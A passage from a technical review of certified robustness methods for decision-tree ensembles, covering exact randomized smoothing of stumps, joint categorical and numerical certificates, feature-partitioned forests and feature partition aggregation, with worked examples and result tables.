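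The smoothed model's true radius is 5.21, the distance to the nearest point where the three stumps' smoothed vote flips, around x1 = 1.75 and x2 = 6.70. The certified radius of 4.39 is smaller, even though the share is exact, because it has to hold for the worst base model with that share, and these stumps are not the worst. DRS uses the ensemble's structure to find the share and then applies the general theorem, whereas Lee and colleagues also use the structure to find the attack.

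#### Keeping the calculation small

Multiplying out every combination is impossible for a large ensemble, since 500 features with two ranges each give 2⁵⁰⁰ combinations. But many combinations give the same total, so DRS stores only the probability of each total.

To keep the number of totals small, DRS rounds the leaf scores. Its stumps score between 0 and 1, and the ensemble predicts the positive class when their average is above 0.5. Rounding each score to a multiple of 0.01 leaves 50,001 possible totals for 500 stumps. The program starts with a total of 0 and adds one group at a time:

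new(t) = Σⱼ old(t − sⱼ) × P(the noisy feature lands in range j)

Here old(t) and new(t) are the probabilities of the total t before and after adding the group, and sⱼ is the group's score in range j. After the last group, the program adds up the probabilities of all totals above the cutoff.

The result is exact for the rounded ensemble, so the operator must deploy that version. Rounding changes the average score by at most 0.005. In a test on handwritten 1s and 5s with Gaussian noise, the model predicted the same class for every image when it used five rounding levels. Its accuracy was 95.6% with 50 levels and 95.1% with 10,000.

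Horváth and colleagues certified about 2,000 images of 2s and 6s in 1.2 seconds, or 0.6 milliseconds per image, using single-precision arithmetic. Double precision took 3 seconds. The ensemble had over 500 stumps, and the machine had 24 processor cores and a GPU. The same calculation also gives the prediction.

DRS has no sampling error, but small arithmetic errors can keep its certificate from being a strict proof when the share is close to the required value. Lee and colleagues used exact arithmetic on very large whole numbers for their general certificate because they could not otherwise control the error. An analyst using DRS could require a slightly higher share to allow for arithmetic error.

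### What exact shares add

Horváth and colleagues certified the same stump ensemble by sampling and by DRS. The table gives certified accuracy on handwritten 1s and 5s with σ = 0.5:

| ℓ2 radius | 1,000 copies | 100,000 copies | Exact share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 92.5% | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| 1.0 | 85.0% | 87.3% | 87.5% |
| 1.5 | 0% | 78.1% | 79.0% |
| 2.0 | 0% | 0% | 65.3% |
| 2.5 | 0% | 0% | 40.5% |

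At radii up to 1.0, 100,000 copies do almost as well as the exact calculation. At a radius of 2.0 they certify nothing, because the largest radius they can certify is 3.81σ, or about 1.9. Using the exact share raised the average certified radius by a third.

The gain is much smaller for ℓ1 budgets, where the noise is uniform between −λ and λ and the radius is 2λ(p − ½). This radius grows linearly with the share p, while Φ⁻¹(p) rises faster and faster as p approaches 1. A slight underestimate of p therefore reduces the ℓ1 radius only slightly. At an ℓ1 radius of 3.5, with λ = 4, sampling certified 74.6% of the images and DRS certified 75.1%.

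### Why deeper trees break the calculation

A single deep tree is easy to smooth exactly, even with numerical features. The probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the probabilities that each feature falls within that leaf's interval. In the example tree from Calzavara and colleagues, the row (12, 7) reaches the leaf worth 0.2 only if the noise lowers x1 to 10 or less and x2 to 5 or less. With σ = 2, each has probability 0.159, so the row reaches the leaf with probability 0.025.

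DRS also works for an ensemble of such trees if no two of them use the same feature. The program then adds one tree at a time, the way it adds groups of stumps. If two trees share a feature, the same noise affects both scores, so multiplying their probabilities gives the wrong distribution.

The error can make a certificate false. Suppose 100 identical stumps each vote for the positive class on 60% of noisy copies. Their votes are always the same, so the ensemble also predicts positive on 60% of copies. A program that treated the stumps as independent would calculate about a 97% chance of a positive majority.

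Grouping solves this problem for stumps because each stump tests only one feature. But a tree that tests x1 and x2 has to join the same group as a tree that tests x2 and x3, along with every other tree that uses any of these features. In an ordinary boosted model, one group may contain nearly all the trees. Computing the group's distribution then requires searching through combinations of the trees' leaves, the same difficulty as in exact verification.

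Horváth and colleagues think the restriction to stumps matters little in practice, because earlier work found deeper ensembles much more sensitive to ℓp changes. That evidence is weak, since the earlier certificates for deeper trees came from an incomplete method that can fail to certify robust inputs. Deeper trees can also represent interactions between features, which a sum of stumps cannot. An operator with a conventional GBDT would have to train a new model to use DRS.

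### Training stumps for noise

Training trees to handle noise usually requires storing noisy copies of the table's rows. But a stump's response to noise is simple enough to calculate, so Horváth and colleagues' training rule uses only the original table and still accounts for every possible noisy copy of its rows.

For each candidate threshold v, the rule gives row i a probability of falling on the left, which under Gaussian noise is Φ((v − xᵢ)/σ). Each row then counts partly on the left and partly on the right. The rule picks the threshold whose two sides have the least mixed classes, measured by entropy, and sets each leaf's score to the positive share of its total weight:

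left score = (left weight of positive rows) / (left weight of all rows)

Suppose the training table has a negative row at 1 and a positive row at 3, with noise of σ = 1 and a threshold of 2. Each row stays on its own side of the threshold with probability 0.841. The leaves therefore score 0.159 and 0.841, instead of the 0 and 1 from ordinary training. Horváth and colleagues prove that the rule's threshold and leaf scores together make the training labels most likely under the noise. Lee and colleagues had weighted rows in a similar way when training their single tree.

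On the breast-cancer table with σ = 1, the benefits were large:

| Training | Accuracy | Certified at ℓ2 radius 0.25 | At 0.5 | At 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean rows | 26.3% | 25.5% | 25.5% | 25.5% |
| Sampled noisy rows | 99.3% | 95.6% | 75.2% | 8.8% |
| Exact noise probabilities | 100% | 97.1% | 86.1% | 30.7% |

The stumps trained on clean rows predicted the same class for nearly every noisy input. This supports the suspicion that clean training hurt the XGBoost and LightGBM models that Li smoothed, although those were deeper ensembles trained on different data.

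Average certified radius can be misleading, because a model that always predicts the same class can still score well on it. On handwritten 2s and 6s with σ = 4, the ensemble trained on clean images did this, and had an average certified radius of 12.2 but an accuracy of only 51.9%. The ensemble trained with exact probabilities had an average certified radius of 1.7 and an accuracy of 95.1%.

#### Boosting toward the certificate

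The simplest training method fits one stump per feature, discards the least informative ones, and weights the rest equally. Horváth and colleagues also adapted two forms of boosting. Their gradient boosting calculates each row's error from a percentile of its noisy scores, rather than from the current prediction, and fits the next stump to correct that error. This percentile determines whether the row is certified at a chosen radius, so a row that the ensemble classifies correctly but cannot yet certify still influences the next stump.

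For images, they used a weighted vote among 20 smoothed stump ensembles. They trained each new ensemble with more weight on the images that the previous ones failed to certify. The combined prediction is safe at any radius where ensembles with more than half of the total voting weight are certified for the same class.

### Results against earlier stump certificates

The table compares DRS with the stump ensembles that Wang and colleagues trained and certified using their dynamic program. All figures are certified accuracies.

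| Data | Budget | Wang and colleagues | DRS, separate stumps | DRS, boosted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | ℓ1, 1.0 | 64.2% | 81.0% | 83.9% |
| Diabetes | ℓ1, 0.05 | 68.2% | 69.5% | 72.1% |
| Handwritten 1s and 5s | ℓ1, 1.0 | 83.8% | 94.1% | 98.1% |
| Handwritten 2s and 6s | ℓ1, 1.0 | 66.5% | 93.9% | 94.1% |
| Breast cancer | ℓ2, 0.7 | 60.6% | 75.2% | 82.5% |
| Sandals and sneakers | ℓ2, 0.4 | 51.5% | 81.2% | 84.5% |
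| Handwritten 1s and 5s | ℓ2, 0.8 | 63.4% | 91.6% | 96.3% |
| Handwritten 2s and 6s | ℓ2, 0.8 | 23.0% | 89.6% | 89.6% |

Where the gain was largest, on 2s and 6s under ℓ2, ordinary accuracy also rose, from 86.3% to 96.3%. The diabetes gains are less certain, because they are 1 to 4 points and results on that table varied by about 3 points between data splits.

These figures compare whole systems, so they cannot show how much of the gain comes from the exact certificate. Wang and colleagues certify an ordinary ensemble, while DRS certifies a vote over noisy copies, and the two also differ in training.

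The ℓ1 models show how much a smoothed model can differ from its base. With λ = 2 on the 2s and 6s, training placed every threshold below −1 or above 1.9. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so without noise the ensemble gives every image the same score. When noise is added, a black pixel exceeds a threshold of 1.9 in 2.5% of noisy copies and a white pixel in 27.5%. The smoothed model classifies images by adding up many such differences.

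With λ = 16, certified accuracy on this task was 82.7% at an ℓ1 radius of 5. Because no pixel's value can change by more than 1, the certificate also covers any change to four pixels. An ℓ1 certificate converts to an ℓ0 budget this way only if the system enforces a fixed range for each feature.

### Certifying categories and numbers together

Many tables contain both numerical columns and categorical ones such as occupation, where the distance between values means little. Horváth and colleagues therefore certify against a joint budget, under which the attacker may change up to k categorical features to any values and also move the numerical features by an ℓ2 distance of up to r.

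DRS adds noise only to the numerical features, so each categorical feature contributes the same score in every noisy copy. That score comes from one stump with a leaf for each category. Changing the category shifts the whole distribution of total scores by a fixed amount. The program finds the worst shift by subtracting the k largest losses, as in the exact ℓ0 method for stumps, then recomputes the vote share and converts it into an ℓ2 radius.

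Suppose x2 in the running example is a category, and tree C gives +1 to its current value and −1 to any other. With σ = 1, x1 stays in its middle range in 68.3% of copies. If the category is unchanged, the total is 4 or 1, so no change to x1 alone can flip the vote. If the attacker changes the category, every total falls by 2, to 2 or −1. The total is then positive in 68.3% of copies, which certifies an ℓ2 radius of 0.48 for x1.

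To limit the effect of a changed category, Horváth and colleagues gave each category a score of either 0.375 or 0.625, depending on its majority class in the training data. Unrestricted scores made the model slightly more accurate but much less robust in the worst case.

They tested the joint certificate on Adult, a US census table used to predict whether income exceeds $50,000, and on Credit, a table of loan applicants. Adult has eight categorical and six numerical features, and Credit has 13 categorical and seven numerical. The numerical features are standardised. The figures below are balanced certified accuracies, which average the certified accuracies of the two classes. They come from five data splits.

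| Data | Features used | Changed categories | ℓ2 radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | numerical only | – | 74.3% | 65.5% | 42.3% | 13.7% |
| Adult | both | 0 | 77.9% | 74.2% | 68.0% | 48.4% |
| Adult | both | 1 | 66.2% | 61.5% | 52.8% | 33.1% |
| Adult | both | 2 | 50.7% | 45.4% | 36.2% | 19.7% |
| Credit | numerical only | – | 59.4% | 51.3% | 39.6% | 19.5% |
| Credit | both | 0 | 65.3% | 64.0% | 62.1% | 53.3% |
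| Credit | both | 1 | 48.2% | 46.1% | 42.1% | 35.4% |
| Credit | both | 2 | 29.8% | 27.9% | 24.5% | 18.7% |

Categorical features make the model more resistant to numerical changes because part of its score does not depend on the numerical features. On the Adult dataset at a radius of 1.0, the model that uses both types does better, even with two categories changed, than the numerical-only model, which has no categorical features to attack.

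The absolute figures are still modest. A model that gave every row the same class would have a balanced certified accuracy of 50% at any budget. On Credit, the stump ensemble falls below 50% with a single changed category. On Adult, it stays above 50% with one changed category and a numerical radius of 0.5, but only barely with two changed categories and no numerical change.

A table with only categorical features needs no smoothing, and the same calculation gives an exact ℓ0 certificate. On the Mushroom dataset, which has 22 categorical features and labels mushrooms as edible or poisonous, certified accuracy was 90.6% without an attack, 87.1% against changes to one feature and 70.5% against changes to three.

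The joint budget doesn't cover an attacker who can set a numerical feature to any value. Against such an attacker, an operator with a stump ensemble can apply the exact ℓ0 method to all columns and omit the noise.

### A joint certificate for any model

Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, remove the restriction to stumps. Their main application is safety filters that classify text and an image together, but their theorem holds for any classifier with discrete and continuous inputs. The method adds Gaussian noise to the continuous features and randomly replaces some of the discrete ones.

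Certifying the two types of feature separately does not certify changes to both at once, because each certificate holds only if the other type of feature keeps its original values. In the running example, with x2 as a category, the original ensemble predicts the same class after any change to x1 or x2 alone, but changing both can change the class.

Smoothing doesn't remove this problem. To find the worst base model, the proof uses the ratio of each noisy copy's probability after the attack to its probability before. The worst model assigns the winning class to the copies with the lowest ratios, since these lose the most weight relative to the others. Because the two kinds of noise are independent, each copy's ratio is the product of a discrete ratio and a Gaussian one. A low ratio for the categorical features can therefore offset a high ratio for the numerical ones, so two separate cutoffs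 cannot describe the worst case.

Delattre and colleagues find a single cutoff t for the product. Let q(z) and q′(z) be the probabilities of drawing the categories z before and after the attack, with γ(z) = q′(z)/q(z), and let r be the numerical distance. The cutoff is the value of t that satisfies

Σ q(z) Φ(u(z)) = p, where u(z) = r/(2σ) + (σ/r)(ln t − ln γ(z))

The lowest possible share after the attack is then

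Σ q′(z) Φ(u(z) − r/σ)

The left side of the first equation rises smoothly with t, so a program can find the cutoff by bisection. It then repeats the calculation for the possible category changes and keeps the lowest share. If no category changes, every γ(z) is 1 and the result is the usual Gaussian certificate.

For example, suppose the noise switches a two-valued category in 25% of copies, with p = 0.95 and σ = 1. If the attacker changes only the category, the share stays at or above 0.85. Changing only the numbers is safe up to a distance of 1.64, but if the attacker also changes the category, the safe distance falls to 1.24. Combining the separate certificates would allow a category change together with a distance of 1.64, even though the share could then fall as low as 0.37.

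#### Results on Adult

Delattre and colleagues tested the certificate on the Adult dataset to check that it works on tables. Their model was a linear support vector machine, which classifies a row by a weighted sum of its features, so the experiment does not measure how well trees would do. With no changed categories, over 30% of rows were both correctly classified and certified at an ℓ2 radius of 1.9, but with two changed categories, none were beyond a radius of 0.75.

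The stump ensembles from DRS show a different pattern on the same table, also with standardised numbers. Their ordinary certified accuracy was 19.1% at a radius of 1.5 with no changed categories, which is lower than the support vector machine's. With two changed categories, they still reached 11.0% at a radius of 1.0. The difference may arise because DRS calculates the exact effect of a changed category, while the general certificate has to allow for the worst possible model, but the models and their training also differ. A model that placed everyone in the lower income group would get roughly 75% at every budget, well above both sets of figures.

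The general certificate could apply to an ordinary GBDT, with trees of any depth that share features, but this would again require sampling. With Delattre and colleagues' defaults of 10,000 copies and a 1% error rate, the numerical radius can't exceed about 3.3σ. The trees would also have to remain accurate when the noise replaces some of the input's categories, and Delattre and colleagues did not test any tree model.

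## Splitting the features among separate models

Smoothing certifies a prediction by taking a vote over altered copies of one row. The vote can instead be taken among separate models that use different columns of the unaltered row. If an attacker changes a column, only the votes of the models that use it can change, whatever the new value is. The models don't have to handle noise or hidden features, so they can be of any type, including boosted trees of any depth.

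### A forest built for a fixed budget

*Feature partitioning for robust tree ensembles and their certification in adversarial scenarios* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2021) applies this idea to decision trees for two-class problems. Its method, Feature Partitioned Forest, splits the features at random into 2b + 1 groups of nearly equal size, where b is the number of features the attacker may change, and trains one tree on each group. An attacker who changes b features can reach at most b groups, so at least b + 1 trees, a majority, give the same output as before.

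Calzavara and colleagues call such a forest robust by construction, but this property concerns the individual trees and does not by itself certify the forest's prediction. Suppose b = 1 and two of three trees are right. An attacker who changes a feature that one of the right trees reads can flip the vote from 2–1 to 1–2, even though the other two trees keep their output. With a single set of groups, the construction alone protects a row only if all the trees agree on it.

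A single tree that uses only a few features is often wrong, so the program repeats the split with new random groups for r rounds and pools the trees. It keeps a round only if that round's trees do better on the training data than always predicting the more common class. The attacker can affect at most rb of the r(2b + 1) trees. For example, with b = 2 and 60 rounds, the forest has 300 trees and the attacker can affect 120. Changing the outcome takes at least 150 wrong votes, so a row is safe if at most 29 trees misclassify it before the attack.

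#### Certification as a covering problem

Examining the row's path through each tree gives a tighter certificate, because changing a feature can alter a tree's vote only if the path tests that feature. For each feature, the program lists the correct trees whose paths test it. It then checks whether any b lists together contain enough trees to overturn the vote. If none do, the row is safe. This check is the partial set cover problem, which is NP-complete.

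In the running example, suppose each stump casts one vote instead of adding its score. All three vote positive, so an attack has to turn two of them. Stumps A and B both test x1, but A changes its vote only if x1 rises, and B only if x1 falls. Calzavara and colleagues therefore keep separate lists for increases and decreases and let the attacker use only one of the two for any feature. Changing x1 then turns at most one stump, so the majority vote stays positive after any change to a single feature.

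They solve the covering problem approximately with two bounds. The quicker one adds up the lengths of the b longest lists. The slower one tries every combination of b lists and counts each tree once. Both are sound but can miss safe rows, since a changed feature does not always change a tree's output. Any row that neither bound certifies goes to a brute-force search over the thresholds.

On a breast-cancer table with 30 features, a forest built for b = 5 kept 81.6% accuracy when an attacker could change three features. The slower bound certified all of that, and the quick bound certified 80.7%. For a forest built for b = 3, the exact figure was 78.1%, while the slower bound certified 76.3% and the quick bound 73.7%. Neither bound certified any row when the attack exceeded the b that the forest was built for. For three changes, brute force took about an hour per row, and the quick bound took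 3.3 milliseconds. Running the bounds before brute force cut the average time per row to 36 seconds.

The table compares exact accuracy under attack with that of two other kinds of forest. In the random-subset forest, each tree uses a random fifth of the features, with no limit on how many trees can use the same feature.

| Data | Changed features | Feature Partitioned Forest | Random-subset forest | Ordinary random forest | Always the commoner class |
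|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 3 | 81.6% | 65.8% | 61.4% | 62.7% |
| Spam emails | 2 | 78.2% | 73.6% | 44.9% | 60.6% |
| Wine | 3 | 61.1% | 44.4% | 0% | 73.0% |

In each case the best forest was built for a larger budget than the attack's. On Wine, a constant prediction would have beaten all three forests. Seven of that dataset's 13 features carry 90% of the importance in a random forest, so an attacker who can change three features can corrupt nearly half of those seven. Calzavara and colleagues point out that no learning method can stay accurate against b arbitrary changes unless the data has more than b good features.

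### One submodel for each group

The covering problem arises because the forest splits the features again in every round, so each feature ends up in many trees. Feature partition aggregation (FPA), the method that Hammoudeh and Lowd propose, splits the features only once and makes up for it with stronger models:

1. Split the d features at random into T groups whose sizes differ by at most one.
2. Train one submodel per group, using every training row but only that group's columns.
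3. To predict, count the submodels' votes and return the class with the most.

The Weather temperature dataset has 128 features, so splitting them into 21 groups puts six or seven in each. Each submodel on this dataset was a full LightGBM ensemble of 500 trees.

The certificate needs only the vote count. Let c₁ be the number of votes for the winning class and c₂ the number for the runner-up. A changed feature belongs to one group, so it can change at most one vote. The most damaging change takes a vote from the winner and gives it to the runner-up, which shortens the lead by 2. After r changes, the winner has at least c₁ − r votes and the runner-up at most c₂ + r, so the winner stays ahead as long as 2r is less than c₁ − c₂. No other class can catch up sooner, because every other class starts at least as far behind. The certified radius is therefore half the lead, rounded down:

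r = ⌊(c₁ − c₂ − t) / 2⌋

Here t is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 if it would go to the winner.

Suppose 21 submodels vote 15 to 6. The lead is 9, and half of that, rounded down, gives a radius of 4. Four changes can bring the vote to 11–10, which leaves the prediction unchanged, but a fifth could make it 10–11.

Training the submodels does not require choosing an attack budget in advance. Each row's certified radius depends on the submodels' vote for that row, with a maximum of (T − 1)/2 when the number of submodels, T, is odd and they all agree. A Feature Partitioned Forest, by contrast, is built for a specific budget. It can also certify smaller budgets, but certifying a larger one requires training a new forest.

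An operator draws the random groups once, before training, and every later prediction uses the same T submodels. The certificate is therefore deterministic: it involves no sampling of copies or confidence level, and it carries no small chance of being false. The proof holds for any split, so the certificate remains valid even if an attacker learns which columns are grouped together.

### Run-off voting for several classes

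With more than two classes, votes for classes below the runner-up don't increase the radius. In an example from Hammoudeh and Lowd, two of four submodels vote for class 0, one for class 1 and one for class 2. Class 0 leads by one vote, so the radius is 0. But the submodel that voted for class 2 gives class 0 a score of 0.2 and class 1 a score of 0, so class 0 would win 3–1 in a vote between only those two classes.

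Run-off voting uses these preferences. Rezaei and colleagues devised it for ensembles that split the training rows among submodels, and it needs no retraining. The first round finds the two classes with the most votes. In the second, each submodel votes for whichever of the two it scores higher. This raises the radius for the four submodels to 1.

An attacker can defeat a run-off winner by getting a rival into the top two and then ahead of the winner in the second round. This takes enough changes for whichever of those steps is harder. The attacker can also knock the winner out in the first round by putting two rivals ahead of it. Moving a vote from the winner to one rival shortens the lead over that rival by 2 and the lead over the other by 1. If the leads are a and b, the number of changes the winner is sure to survive is

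s(a, b) = 1 + min[ s(a − 2, b − 1), s(a − 1, b − 2) ]

The recursion stops and returns 0 when both leads are at most 1, unless both equal 1. The program repeats these calculations for all possible rivals and keeps the lowest result.

Run-off voting raised the best median radius from 9 changed pixels to 12 on handwritten digits, and from 11 to 13 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. With only two classes it has no effect, because both rounds have the same candidates.

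### From votes to numbers

To predict a number, FPA takes the median of the submodels' predictions. As with ablation, it checks the median by a two-way vote at each end of the permitted range. This works for an odd number of submodels because the median is above a limit exactly when most of the predictions are.

Suppose the permitted range for a temperature is 12°C to 18°C. Of 21 submodels, two predict less than 12, fifteen predict a value in the range, and four predict more than 18. The vote is 17 to 4 at the upper limit, which gives a radius of 6, and 19 to 2 at the lower limit, which gives a radius of 8. The prediction is therefore guaranteed to stay in the range after any six changes. Six submodels are wrong, as in the 15–6 vote, but the radius is 6 instead of 4 because errors in opposite directions partly cancel.

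The experiments centre the range on the true value, which an operator does not know when the model is in use. The calculation works for any two limits, so the operator can instead centre the range on the prediction, or use a single limit, such as the price above which a loan needs a second valuation.

### Changes made before training

All the certificates for an already trained model take that model as given, so they offer no protection if the attacker also altered its training data. A poisoning attack changes the training data. A backdoor attack changes both the training data and the row given to the model later, so that a planted pattern triggers the wrong prediction.

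FPA's radius covers changes to features both in the training data and at prediction time. Suppose an attacker has controlled one sensor in a network for years and has falsified its reading in every training row. Only one submodel reads that column. The others learn from the same columns and labels as they would have without the attack, so they are identical and vote the same way. If the attacker also falsifies the sensor's reading in the new row, this affects only the same submodel, so a feature altered in both places counts once. In Hammoudeh and Lowd's definition, the prediction is safe as long as the total number of features altered in training, at prediction time or both is at most r.

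The attacker may alter the column in every training row. Defences that split up the rows, such as Levine and Feizi's deep partition aggregation, base their guarantees on the number of altered rows, and these guarantees typically hold only when less than 1% of the table's rows are altered. On Weather, which has over 3 million training rows, FPA certified 35.1% of test predictions against changes to seven features, or about 21 million altered values.

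The proof requires deterministic training, so a submodel that samples rows at random needs a fixed seed. The feature groups must also stay separate while the data is prepared. If a pipeline deletes every row with a missing value, an attacker can change the training rows of every submodel by blanking out parts of one column. Filling gaps in one column from the values in another creates a similar link. Hammoudeh and Lowd suggest tuning the split on validation data, which they say need not be clean. But the theorem treats the groups as fixed, so an operator who relies on the training-time guarantee should choose them using data the attacker cannot reach.

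The basic guarantee assumes correct training labels. Every submodel learns from the same labels, so one false label could in principle change all the votes. Hammoudeh and Lowd give two remedies, both of which ensure that only one submodel uses any given label. One splits the training rows among the submodels as well as the columns. The other lets every submodel see all the rows but treat most of them as unlabelled, which requires a learning method that can use such rows. The same vote formula then limits the combined number of altered features and false labels. With 21 submodels, however, each would learn from only about a twenty-first of the labels. Hammoudeh and Lowd prove these guarantees but do not test the accuracy of the resulting ensembles.

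### Results on tables

The table shows certified accuracy on Weather and on Ames, the 352-feature house-price dataset. The permitted error is 3°C on Weather and 15% of the true price on Ames. The ablation figures are for the refined version by Jia and colleagues.

| Changed features | Weather, FPA | Weather, ablation | Ames, FPA | Ames, ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.3% | 76.6% | 84.6% | 67.2% |
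| 1 | 77.4% | 56.7% | 72.0% | 59.7% |
| 2 | 68.2% | 46.2% | 58.7% | 49.5% |
| 3 | 59.0% | 41.2% | 50.2% | 41.3% |
| 4 | 50.0% | 36.2% | 43.7% | 37.5% |
| 5 | 43.9% | 33.0% | 38.2% | 35.5% |
| 7 | 35.1% | 27.3% | 32.4% | 32.8% |
| 10 | 22.9% | 24.0% | 31.4% | 32.1% |

Always predicting the training median would score 21.9% on Weather and 31.4% on Ames at every budget, so neither method is much use in the bottom row. On Ames, both methods score close to 31.4% at budgets of about six changes or more.

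Each figure is the best of ten settings for that budget, but an operator has to choose one number of submodels. That choice trades accuracy against radius. The next table gives ordinary accuracy and median certified robustness for single ensembles, with LightGBM submodels and with linear ones.

| Submodels | Weather, LightGBM | Weather, linear | Ames, LightGBM | Ames, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
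| 5 | 85.3%, median 2 | 83.3%, median 2 | 84.6%, median 1 | 82.1%, median 1 |
| 11 | 82.5%, median 3 | 79.6%, median 2 | 78.5%, median 2 | 74.4%, median 1 |
| 15 | 81.1%, median 3 | 76.2%, median 3 | 73.0%, median 2 | 66.6%, median 2 |
| 21 | 76.1%, median 4 | 67.1%, median 2 | 65.5%, median 3 | 61.6%, median 2 |
| 31 | 67.1%, median 3 | 58.7%, median 2 | 57.7%, median 2 | 53.6%, median 0 |

Hammoudeh and Lowd's main result is that FPA certified a median radius of 4 on Weather and 3 on Ames, compared with 1 on each for ablation. FPA only just reached both medians. On Weather, the ensemble of 21 submodels certified 50.01% of rows at a radius of 4. On Ames, it certified 147 of the 293 test rows at a radius of 3, and one fewer would have lowered the median to 2.

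That comparison also favours FPA because only FPA used boosted trees. When both methods use linear models, FPA's best median on Weather is 3, at 76.2% accuracy, while ablation's median is 1, at 75.2%. On Ames, FPA's best median is 2, at 66.6%, and ablation's is 1, at 67.2%. Splitting the features therefore accounts for two of the three extra features on Weather and one of the two on Ames, and boosted trees account for the rest.

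FPA's advantage comes from better votes, not a more generous formula. If an ablation model kept six Weather features per copy and won the same 15/21 of the votes, its certificate would also be 4 features. But with six features per copy, the linear ablation model was accurate on only 47.3% of rows, while FPA's 21 linear submodels, which read about six features each, reached 67.1%. Most of the difference is probably because each FPA submodel specialises in one fixed set of columns, while the ablation model has to handle whichever six it gets.

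FPA is also much faster, because it makes one prediction per submodel, while ablation scores up to 100,000 copies of the row. Certifying a row took 0.1 milliseconds on Weather and 0.35 on Ames, 3,134 and 1,082 times faster than ablation. The prediction and its certificate come from the same votes, so both would fit within a fraud scorer's 2-millisecond limit. Training 31 LightGBM submodels on Weather took under five minutes, compared with almost an hour and a half for one linear ablation model.

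### What the split costs

The ensembles of 21 submodels were 17 points less accurate on Weather and 23 points less accurate on Ames than a single LightGBM model that reads all the columns. The experiments don't show how much robustness the split adds, because Hammoudeh and Lowd did not run an exact verifier on the single model. The vote formula gives that model a radius of 0, but its exact ℓ0 radius may be higher on many rows.

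Some of the loss comes from interactions between features. Suppose a payment is suspicious when the card's country differs from the delivery country. If the two columns are in different groups, no submodel can compare them, and voting cannot recover the comparison. Boosted trees are especially good at finding such combinations, so the split can hurt them more than it hurts linear models. An analyst who knows about an important interaction can put its columns in the same group.

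#### Weak submodels and redundant columns

Each wrong vote cancels a right one, so a two-class ensemble with an odd number T of submodels needs (T + 1)/2 + r right votes to certify r changes. For a radius of 4, 15 of 21 submodels (71%) must be right. With 51 submodels the share falls to 59% (30 votes), but each submodel then reads only two or three columns and is more often wrong. On Weather, the median radius falls to 1 at 51 submodels, with an accuracy of 55.3%.

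The method therefore works best on tables whose columns partly repeat each other, so that most submodels can predict correctly from their own group of features. If one column determines the outcome, only one submodel has access to it, and the others can outvote that submodel even without an attack. An ordinary model would at least be accurate on such a table. FPA requires more than the minimum that Calzavara and colleagues describe, because having more than b good features is not enough if those features are in only a few of the groups.

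#### Random and chosen groups

The choice of groups matters a lot on images. Neighbouring pixels carry similar information, so Hammoudeh and Lowd gave each submodel a regular grid of pixels spread over the whole picture. Compared with random groups, this raised certified accuracy by up to 15.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 11.9 on handwritten digits. Giving each submodel its own patch of the picture worked much worse than random groups, partly because many patches missed the centre.

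Columns in a table have no such layout. When Hammoudeh and Lowd assigned every T-th column of Weather to the same group, the result was better than a random split for 11 submodels, worse for 21 and about the same for 31. Results also vary between random splits. Across ten random splits with 11 submodels, certified accuracy at a radius of 4 averaged 42.5%, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points. With 21 submodels, only 50.01% of rows reached the median radius of 4, so another split might well have given a median of 3.

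An analyst can try several splits and keep the best. Columns that measure nearly the same thing are more useful in different groups, because each can then support a separate vote, unless they all come from one data source. The columns that encode a single categorical feature belong in one group, since they change together.

#### Letting the groups overlap

Weak submodels would improve if they could share columns, but an attacker could then change several submodels' votes by altering one shared column. With sharing, finding the most damaging set of columns is again a covering problem, and it is NP-hard in general.

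Hammoudeh and Lowd tested a compromise with a bound that is fast to compute. They split the features into φT small groups and give each group to φ of the φT submodels, so each submodel still reads about a T-th of the features. An attacker who alters one group can at worst turn all φ of its submodels toward a rival class. If w of them had voted for the winner and v for the rival, the lead shrinks by w + φ − v. The method computes this loss for every group and adds up the largest ones. The prediction is safe as long as the total does not exceed the lead, with the usual adjustment for ties. The bound can be loose because two groups may share a submodel, whose vote is then counted twice.

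On Weather with T = 11, sharing each group among 11 submodels raised certified accuracy from 78.9% to 80.7% for one feature change and from 58.9% to 61.9% for three. For five changes, certified accuracy fell from 19.4% to 17.5%, probably because the looseness of the bound adds up. Results also varied less between random splits. The method needed 121 submodels instead of 11, and for T = 31 the gains were under one percentage point.

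Ablation uses overlapping subsets but avoids the covering problem because it draws them from all subsets of a given size. Every feature appears in the same share of those subsets, so a counting formula is enough.

### Looking inside the submodels

FPA's radius is the best possible if changing any feature can make the submodel that uses it vote for any class. Real submodels are often more robust than that. A boosted ensemble that uses six features may cast the same vote however one of them is changed, and the vote formula does not account for this.

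*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same weakness in ensembles that split up the training data to resist false labels. According to Mohgaonkar and colleagues, treating the submodels as black boxes makes the guarantees overly conservative. Their method, EnsembleCert, first works out how many false labels it takes to change each submodel's prediction, then combines these numbers into a certificate for the vote. With robust submodels, a few large partitions gave stronger guarantees than many small ones. This casts doubt on the habit of adding submodels to gain robustness, although the finding does not carry over directly to trees and altered features, because the experiments used very wide neural networks and false labels.

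A similar calculation would tighten FPA's guarantee for changes made at prediction time. In a two-class vote, an exact search can find the fewest features an attacker must change to flip each submodel that votes for the winning class. Because the groups do not overlap, these numbers add up, and the best attack starts with the submodels that need the fewest changes. In the 15–6 vote, the attacker must flip five submodels. If three can be flipped with one change each and all the others need at least two, the attack takes at least 3 + 4 = 7 changes, and the radius is at least 6 instead of 4. Each search covers only six or seven columns, so it is far smaller than a search on a model that uses all 128. The larger radius would not cover poisoning, since an attacker who alters a training column can change the submodel itself.

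Counting votes also limits the damage a single submodel can do, a protection that other ways of combining submodels can lose. *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (2026) trains classifiers on different feature subsets but adds up the class probabilities of a randomly chosen few. Suppose 21 submodels on separate columns split 15 to 6 as before, each with 60% confidence in its choice. The winning class then leads the sum of probabilities by 15 × 0.2 − 6 × 0.2 = 1.8. An attacker who lowers one of the fifteen submodels' confidence in that class from 60% to 0% shortens the lead by 1.2, so changing two features could reverse it. The sum therefore has a guaranteed radius of 1, compared with 4 for the vote.

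## Training tree ensembles that are easier to certify

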